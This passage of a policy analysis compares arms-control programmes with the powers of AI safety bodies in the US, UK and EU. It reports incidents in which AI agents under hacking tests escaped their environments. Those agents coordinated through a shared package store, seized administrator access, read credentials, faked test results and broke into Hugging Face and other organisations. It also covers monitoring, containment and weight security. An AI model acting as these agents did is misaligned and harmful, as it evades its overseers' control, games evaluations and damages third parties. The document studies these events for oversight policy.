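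Few states accepted Russia's allegations. Lentzos counted 42 states, besides the United States and Ukraine, that rejected them. Eight supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought its questions needed answers, but no other country joined it in alleging a violation. Twelve took no side and 25 left no written view. The meeting still ended without a resolution (Quinn, 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*). Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, but on 2 November only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

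Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had told the Security Council in March that the UN knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. She added that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, and the UN repeated both statements in October. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate like the one that monitored the Cape Ray. Many countries want one, but the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001.

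In November 2018 Georgia invited experts from 17 countries to tour the Lugar Center, and they found nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. The visit was only a partial substitute for a surprise inspection because the host arranged it, but it was much better evidence than a denial. Independent scientists who examined Russia's claims about Ukraine also rejected them. The case against Russia's allegations is strong, even though no international team has settled the matter on site.

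The story revived in Washington in June 2026, when the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* reported her office's account of it. *Ukraine’s Biolabs* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, treated the release as vindication. Raymond's *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (2026) rejected Gabbard's claims, and Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) made light of them. The dispute was over what the laboratories did with the funding, which proof that they received it does not settle.

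### Would a civilian sponsor have been safer?

Critics argue that a defence agency should not have been paying for public health laboratories. One of Russia's four points did little more than name DTRA as the sponsor. DTRA also develops bombs and advises on targets, so anyone suspicious of the laboratories can point to a real military connection.

Defenders reply that no civilian agency had both the money and the mandate. The programme was set up to secure germ collections and employ scientists left over from the Soviet weapons effort, and Congress funded that from the defence budget. Health and aid agencies worked on disease abroad, but guarding samples against theft was not their main business. Civilian status also doesn't protect a sponsor from a hostile government. Russia expelled the US Agency for International Development in 2012, after two decades of work that included public health.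 In 1997 Cuba complained that insects had come from a State Department crop-spraying aircraft. That was the only earlier complaint to reach a special meeting under the biological convention.

The reply better explains why the Pentagon started the work than why it kept all of it. Once a laboratory was mainly diagnosing animal disease, a health or agriculture department could have taken over as its public sponsor if Congress had moved the money. Russia would probably have made its accusations anyway, but it would have had a harder time convincing others. The accusations do not seem to have driven the host countries away. Just before the Geneva meeting, eight other countries, including Iraq, joined the United States and Ukraine in a statement praising CTR's contribution to health security.

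### Iraq: disarmament by order

Iraq had earlier gone through the most intrusive compulsory disarmament the UN has attempted. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which was legally binding and which Iraq accepted as a condition of the ceasefire. It ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any material usable in nuclear weapons. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect and destroy them, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. The trade embargo would stay until Iraq complied.

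The inspectors could visit undeclared sites in Iraq without asking permission, and they had their own helicopters and the use of an American U-2 spy plane. By the end of 1998 they had supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty. The nuclear inspectors uncovered and dismantled a secret uranium enrichment effort far larger than outsiders had suspected. In 1996 UNSCOM demolished al-Hakam, a factory that Iraq had passed off as an animal-feed plant and had used to make anthrax and botulinum toxin. CTR could not have done this, because it relies on governments asking for help, and Iraq was hiding the factory's purpose.

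Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when a team tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. That September Iraq held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors had found documents on the nuclear programme. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until the summer of 1995. It was forced to admit more that summer, first by UNSCOM's evidence and then by the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes. Cooperation broke down in 1998. The inspectors left that December, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

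Enforcing the resolution therefore required a military defeat, an embargo that caused severe hardship for ordinary Iraqis, repeated threats of air strikes and a Security Council willing to keep up the pressure. Support in the council weakened as Russia, France and China lost patience with the embargo, and weakened further after reports in early 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Those reports gave Russia some basis for its later worry that CTR could expose its secrets.

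Compelling Iraq to disarm also failed to produce certainty. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not later prove they were gone. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly on the ground that Iraq still had them. The American team that later searched the country concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The inspectors had done most of their job, but they needed Iraqi records and witnesses to show it.

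### When Washington loses interest

Nunn promised the Senate in 1991 that his programme was not foreign aid, but by 2025 it was affected by the Trump administration's Foreign Assistance Review. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency says it is adapting CTR to that review and to a greater emphasis on sharing the burden with allies. The agency's net costs fell by $95.1 million, or 4.8 percent, in fiscal 2025. It attributes part of the fall to grant reductions and a "refocus" of unnamed CTR programmes. A separate executive order had required agencies to end or change grants and contracts that did not match the administration's priorities.

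The Department of War attributes its lower 2027 request to the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which puts defending the United States and deterring China first and expects allies to take primary responsibility for their own defence. The department calls CTR its "foremost and most comprehensive tool" for preventing the spread of WMD, and does not argue that the programme has failed or finished its work. It justifies the cut in the same words it uses for cuts to humanitarian aid and to support for forces fighting Islamic State. It would increase funding for exercises with friendly countries by half and hold more of them in the Indo-Pacific. The cut seems to reflect a change in the department's priorities more than a judgement on the programme. Congress has the final say on the amount.

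Even before 2013, Congress was cutting the programme's funding for projects in Russia, increasing it for other countries and pressing the Russian government to pay for the upkeep of its own security equipment. That was reasonable because Russia's economy had recovered. Sharing costs also makes sense for a wealthy ally such as South Korea. It makes less sense for Liberia or Sierra Leone, which also signed the 2022 statement, unless another donor contributes.

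An American funding cut is easier to reverse than a host's refusal, because the host may still be willing when the money returns, though the specialists may have found other jobs by then. Funding for readiness is especially vulnerable to cuts. CTR stays prepared for chemical elimination missions, and in a year without one, it has no results from that spending to show a budget committee.

### What consent can deliver

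When the owner of a hazard wants to get rid of it but lacks the means, a programme based on consent can work for decades without an embargo or military force. It also gives outsiders the owner's knowledge of the hazard. Such knowledge took years to extract from Iraq and was never complete.

Some kinds of work survive a refusal better than others. When Russia withdrew, the silos that crews had blown up stayed destroyed, but the new alarms and fences at its warhead stores came to depend entirely on Russian budgets and guards. This is a reason to do irreversible work first, while the host is willing, and to have the host pay for and run the rest well before the agreement expires.

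A program that depends on consent cannot remove a weapon that its owner wants to keep or has hidden. CTR did nothing about the new missiles Russia was building, and it would not have found al-Hakam, Iraq's secret biological weapons plant. A binding treaty with its own inspectors can deal with some of these weapons, as it did with Russia's declared chemical weapons, but governments have to accept it before the dispute begins.

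## What can government AI safety bodies do now?

Russia could refuse CTR's help because it was a sovereign state. Most advanced AI models belong to companies, and a government can pass laws that bind the companies in its territory, so it can choose how much its AI safety body may do without a company's agreement.

The United States and Britain rely mostly on companies' agreement. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute, in Britain's science ministry, test the models that companies let them access. The European Union has made its AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for enforcing a law.

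| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A unit of the Commerce Department, with no statutory power over companies | A unit of the science ministry, with no statutory power over companies | The EU's AI Act of 2024 |
| Access to models before release | By agreement with the company | By agreement with the company | No clear right; it can demand access to models on the EU market |
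| Power to publish | Yes, but it has stopped | Yes, and it does | Yes, if it protects trade secrets |
| Power to halt or fine | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU and impose fines |
| Capacity to act in an incident | Can analyse and advise | Can analyse and advise | Receives companies' incident reports and can require corrective measures |

### The American centre

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017, updated 2026) describes its AI work as research, testing, writing guidelines and standards, and helping people apply them. NIST's access to models has depended on agreements with developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major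 new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or give the public access to the results.

In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI was in poor shape (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. DTRA spent $10 million on building and testing a single hydrolysis system for Syria. On its current budget, CAISSI would probably struggle to test every major release thoroughly, and struggle even more to keep a team on call for emergencies.

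The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also running the centre. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The White House has meanwhile taken a larger part in running the centre. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to work under them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press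 that staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political officials will alter or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The supporters have a point, because CAISSI cannot act on a dangerous result itself and needs the attention of someone who can. But the critics' worry is harder to dismiss while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders couldn't tell if an official had softened a report. Publication was also CAISSI's main way to pressure a company without another agency's help.

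### Who decides which models the government tests?

The main federal testing scheme now belongs to the security agencies. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the scheme, and gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) only a consulting role.

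The agencies first develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

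Every step depends on the developer's agreement. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. If the NSA found on the twenty-ninth day that a model was dangerous, the order would give it no power to delay the release. The NSA could try to persuade the company to wait, or take its findings to an agency with other powers.

The NSA is a sensible choice to judge models' hacking ability, because it employs people who do such work. Secrecy is also partly justified, since a detailed public test could teach attackers what to try. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The order also has no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted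 partners. These are reasonable complaints, and outside experts with security clearances could check the tests without making them public.

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that officials did not release the document, say what the tests measure or give a starting date.

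According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the problem. The scheme also covers only hacking, so it would leave out a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a related memorandum that is closer to CTR in spirit, because the government would help the owners of a hazard to guard it. It directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing and technical support. These owners, however, are among the richest companies in the world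 and need the government's expertise more than its money.

### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump and the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, and an executive order issued that day required federal agencies to do the same. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but as of early November the administration had not said how it would check that they were doing so.

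A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for carrying out the Accord. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

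The Accord got its first firm deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that day, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies are therefore due to have auditors a month before there are common standards to audit against. That is tolerable if the auditors spend the month learning how each company works. A larger weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under detailed accounting rules and a regulator that can punish them, and the Accord so far has neither.

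The Accord could still achieve something that CAISSI cannot, because an auditor inside a company may see its security arrangements, test environments and unreleased models, while a government tester may see only the finished model. How much the public or the government learns will depend on what the auditors must report, and to whom.

### What Britain gets by agreement

The UK institute has as little legal power as CAISSI but does more with it. Anthropic lets it test some models before release. The institute was among the bodies that tried to get around Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June 2026 launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

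The institute also publishes results that are uncomfortable for the companies. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were switched off and no one was defending the network. The institute said the result supported a "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability on OpenAI's scale.

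Funding explains part of the difference. If CAISSI's $10 million is about an eighth of the institute's budget, the institute has roughly $80 million a year to hire specialists and build such tests. That makes it useful to companies, which get skilled testing and some public credibility in return for access.

The institute is in a weaker position than DTRA was in Ukraine, because AI companies want to sell their models and don't need anything the institute offers. It can publish a warning about a model it has tested, but it cannot require a company to provide a model for testing or delay a release.

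### What the European Union can compel

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. It puts extra duties on companies whose models are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. These companies must test their models, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

These duties had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

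Under the Act, the AI Office normally begins by asking for documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through the company's API or by other technical means. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the European market. A company that refuses access or ignores a required measure can be fined for that alone.

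This is compulsory authority, and neither CAISI nor the UK institute has anything comparable. But it works through documents and penalties. The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not let officials enter a data centre and shut down a machine, and a company can challenge a fine in court. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot stop an American company from running the same model in California.

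The first real test of these powers may come soon. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters relayed. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models.

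The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Their argument is stronger for unreleased models than for those already on sale in Europe, because a maker's duties continue after release. If the lawyers are right, the strongest law of its kind would not cover some of the most capable models during the months when only their developers have them.

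### Export control

The American government has already used a law that does not mention AI safety to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department, issued under its export control powers, to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer.

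The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls can apply inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government gave it no written evidence that would let others judge the matter. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if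 it used a fair and transparent legal process.

The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and allowed a limited return, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access to Mythos 5 first. The department lifted the remaining restrictions the following week, after Anthropic promised, according to DW, to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick warned that he could bring the restrictions back.

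The Commerce Department thus used a compulsory power to obtain promises that the government could only request under the voluntary framework. The episode also shows that the government can act quickly on a model that a company runs on its own servers, since the service went offline the same day.

Export control is still a poor fit for safety in general. The order was based on users' nationality, so Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to separate them from everyone else. Restricting a model that was dangerous even when used by Americans would require a different law.

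### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

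These demands are compulsory. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce them, so it can obtain internal records that CAISI could only ask the company to share voluntarily. If the FTC finds a violation, it can order the company to stop, or ask a court to do so, and seek penalties if the company later breaks the order. It can also make a company delete a model. Under a 2021 settlement, the maker of the photo app Ever had to delete the facial recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

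The FTC has to show that a company misled consumers or caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. This standard fits a false statement about a model's safeguards well, but it is harder to apply to an agent that breaks into another business during a test, because the victim may not be a consumer of the product. The FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deception, which gives the Accord some legal force. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

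### Law enforcement and cybersecurity

Police powers come closest to fieldwork in the ordinary sense. With a judge's warrant, the FBI can search a company's premises and seize its computers. It can also act on a hazard remotely. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States. The FBI had a court's authorisation but did not ask the owners first.

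Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But a warrant requires evidence connected with a crime, which is hard to obtain before anything has happened. The main federal hacking offences also require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so they apply much more readily to a criminal who uses an AI agent to attack a bank than to a company whose agent left its test environment.

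CISA can issue binding directives that require civilian federal agencies to repair a flaw or remove a product, but it can only offer help to almost everyone else. In 2017 its parent department used such a directive to make agencies remove software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. A directive could also make civilian agencies remove an unsafe AI model, but it would not apply to a private hospital or bank.

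The June order also created a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA work with companies that volunteer. It coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms which are real and helps distribute the repairs. This is useful when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, and it could prevent much duplicated effort. The clearinghouse has no power to make a private company install a repair. The Congressional Research Service also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in 2027.

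### Where the powers fall short

The table applies the five parts of operational authority to the three AI bodies, with the nearest American power held by another agency.

| Part of operational authority | CAISSI | UK institute | EU AI Office | Nearest power elsewhere in the US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding work at a site someone else owns | No programme | Grants for research, not for securing companies' sites | No programme | Security agencies can offer companies technical support |
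| Entering and inspecting | Tests models by agreement | Tests models by agreement | Can demand documents and access to a model | FBI search with a warrant; FTC demands for records and testimony |
| Taking custody, moving or destroying | No | No | Can have a model withdrawn from sale, but cannot take it | FBI seizure with a warrant; deletion under an FTC order |
| Ordering a halt | No | No | Yes, within the EU market | Commerce Department, through export controls |
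| Using force | No | No | No | Police and armed forces, under their own laws |

CAISI and the UK institute have almost none of the five parts and must leave any action to others. DTRA also only advised on export licences, but its reviewers had an established role in the process. No public rule gives CAISI a similar role when the Commerce Department considers restricting a model, even though CAISI is part of that department.

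The American agencies with compulsory powers can use them only for legal reasons that are loosely related to how dangerous a model is. The Commerce Department needs a foreign user, the FTC needs a wronged consumer, and the FBI needs evidence of a crime. If an American company kept a dangerous model for its own use, with no foreign staff and no false claims about it, none of these agencies might have grounds to act until the model had caused harm.

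The EU's powers depend much more directly on risk. But they are less certain before a model goes on sale in Europe, and harder to use because the developers and most of their computers are elsewhere.

The government also has a gap in incident response. The FBI can investigate a break-in and CISA can help the victim, but neither was set up to work out why a model is misbehaving or how to contain it. The people best able to answer those questions work for the developer and, in smaller numbers, for the government testers. No public arrangement requires the testers to join the response or guarantees them access to the model during the incident.

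## Which AI safety tasks resemble DTRA's fieldwork?

Whether AI testers need a place in incident response depends on what they would do there. CTR pays to eliminate weapons and secure the ones that remain. It also helps partner countries detect and intercept dangerous materials in transit. Each of these four tasks has a rough equivalent in AI, and securing weapons has the closest.

### Eliminate: retiring a model

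Retiring a dangerous model is the AI safety task most like scrapping a missile. The owner stops every running copy, then deletes the model's weights or locks them away. OpenAI had to do this in July 2026, after its AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had shut down all work with that family of models and locked its weights by 23 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

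OpenAI (2026) described the main model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. As with DTRA's count of warheads, "deactivated" does not mean destroyed, and anyone with the key can still run the encrypted model. One reason to keep a copy is that investigators may want to test how the model behaves.

Retiring a model does not remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found decryption material and forging code that earlier agents had left in a shared software store, and used them to make themselves administrators of the store. A dangerous model may also have helped to produce others, so OpenAI also stopped work on models derived from the main one.

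Elimination has no good counterpart once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them can keep them. The same is true of a dangerous dataset, such as one that would help someone make a virus more harmful.

### Secure: protecting the weights

CTR improved security at Russian warhead stores. Protecting model weights from theft is similar work. The owner limits who can reach the files, encrypts them, watches for large transfers and tests the defences. Developers have their own reasons to do this well, because a thief would get for free what they spent heavily to train, but they may need government help against foreign spies. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres and to open federal security services to the industry.

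A stocktake can reveal the theft of a warhead but not of model weights, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. The model may also try to escape. A laboratory that holds live germs is therefore a better comparison than a warhead store, because it has to keep thieves out and the germs in. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in October 2026 CISA and the NSA led voluntary guidance on sealing the environments in which developers test models.

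Outsiders can also use a model without taking its weights. Tom's Hardware reported that a small group got into Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, by guessing its online location. They knew how Anthropic named its models because of a breach at another company. Anthropic can shut off that kind of access, but it could not stop someone from using a copy of the weights.

### Detect: watching for escaped or misused agents

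Radiation detectors and nuclear-test stations work because uranium gives off radiation and an explosion shakes the ground, no matter who is responsible. An AI agent breaking into a company's computers leaves no such physical evidence. It sends commands over ordinary connections, often with a real user's password.

The sensors also belong to private companies. The company under attack or the one running the agents is likely to notice an attack first, and either can miss the early signs. In the July break-in, each early probe was too weak to set off an alert, according to SANS, a security training institute whose former research chief co-wrote a study of the incident. A public body could collect reports from many companies and look for patterns that no single company would see. This would be organised like DTRA's monitoring network, but it would work only if the companies reported.

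### Interdict: chips and stolen weights

Stopping AI chip smuggling is much like CTR's border work. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, and smugglers have to move them as freight, past customs officers who can open the crates. Unlike plutonium, most of these chips are legal goods, and whether a sale is an offence depends on the buyer. The seized missile-fuel ingredient that DTRA disposed of in 2025 is a closer comparison because it also has ordinary industrial uses.

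Intercepting stolen model weights bears little resemblance to DTRA's fieldwork. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could send it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. If the owner capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, the transfer would take more than 11 days, long enough for someone to notice. The best place to stop the theft is therefore inside the developer's own network, so interdiction is part of securing the weights. Police might later seize a drive, but they could not know whether it held the only copy.

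Escaped agents fall in between, because they need computers to work from. In July the agents used a hacked customer account at Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for their attack. Whoever controls such a base can shut it down, much as port authorities can hold a ship.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but they could all reach one internal service, a store of software packages called Artifactory.

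The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators explain that many of the tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's developers put the share of impossible tasks at 30 to 40 percent. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

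A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June that agents were probing its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July.

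Hugging Face detected the attack itself and, according to METR, cut the agents off on 13 July. The agents had first got secret data out of its systems early on 11 July, and had run their own commands there that afternoon. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had told law enforcement and did not know which model was behind the attack.

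Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and OpenAI did not know that the agents were responsible for the incident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a new alert drew attention to agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets and took full control of a server.

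**Notifying victims.** On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident the next day. It later said that the agents had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners directly.

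OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and written reasoning. Hugging Face had its own system logs. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it also recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside server they were using as a base. From this evidence, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so access to those records changed the explanation.

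METR's access depended on OpenAI's consent. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI by invitation. OpenAI agreed on the questions with them, chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. METR says it flagged any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model. They found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, although all the fakes they saw were small tests.

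### What a public team could have added (reasoning)

OpenAI's account of its response names several outside helpers but no government technical team. The table is therefore based on a hypothetical team with specialists on call, and it uses the five parts of operational authority.

| Moment | What a public team could have added | Power it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: first alert | A second opinion on whether the test should continue | Entering and inspecting; ordering a halt if OpenAI disagreed |
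| 5–7 July: repair and restart | A check that the rebuilt environment was sealed | Entering and inspecting; ordering a halt until it passed |
| 11–16 July: Hugging Face's response | Analysts, and an AI model that would accept the forensic work | Funding and working at the site, with Hugging Face's consent |
| 16–20 July: two separate investigations | A comparison of Hugging Face's evidence with developers' records | Entering and inspecting, unless the developers agreed to share |
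| 19 July: attack on OpenAI's systems | An earlier stop to all the tests | Ordering a halt |
| From 20 July: evidence | An independent copy of the transcripts and network records | Entering and inspecting; taking custody of copies |
| From 20 July: other victims | Direct warnings to the services involved | None of the five, once it had the names |
| 23–29 July: locking the model | A search for forgotten copies | Entering and inspecting; taking custody |

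Comparing the two companies' evidence might have helped the most while requiring the least power. When the companies finally talked on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory had appeared in its investigation. A body that held both sets of records could have made the link as early as 17 July, two days before the agents attacked OpenAI's systems, if Hugging Face had found the address by then. OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face found it.

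The value of an earlier halt is less certain. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so an outsider who saw the 27 June alert might also have let the test run. OpenAI's staff had noticed the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not learned how significant it was. An outside team would have had less interest in finishing the test, but it might also have stopped many harmless tests.

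Better monitoring inside OpenAI could have detected the problem sooner than any visiting team. The company estimates that its current system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if staff don't respond to an alert. A public team might do more good by checking that such systems work than by trying to replace them.

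None of these steps needs force, and several need only the companies' agreement. Punishing a company afterwards is a separate matter, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that existing American law may offer no clear answer. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

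### Anthropic's incidents

Hugging Face at least knew that someone had attacked it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left them connected.

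Anthropic started the review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day and identified the three incidents on 24 July. It contacted the victims on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and they might never have found out without Anthropic's search.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, so an outsider's request for data helped uncover a break-in. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, but in September it judged that the models had behaved recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real.

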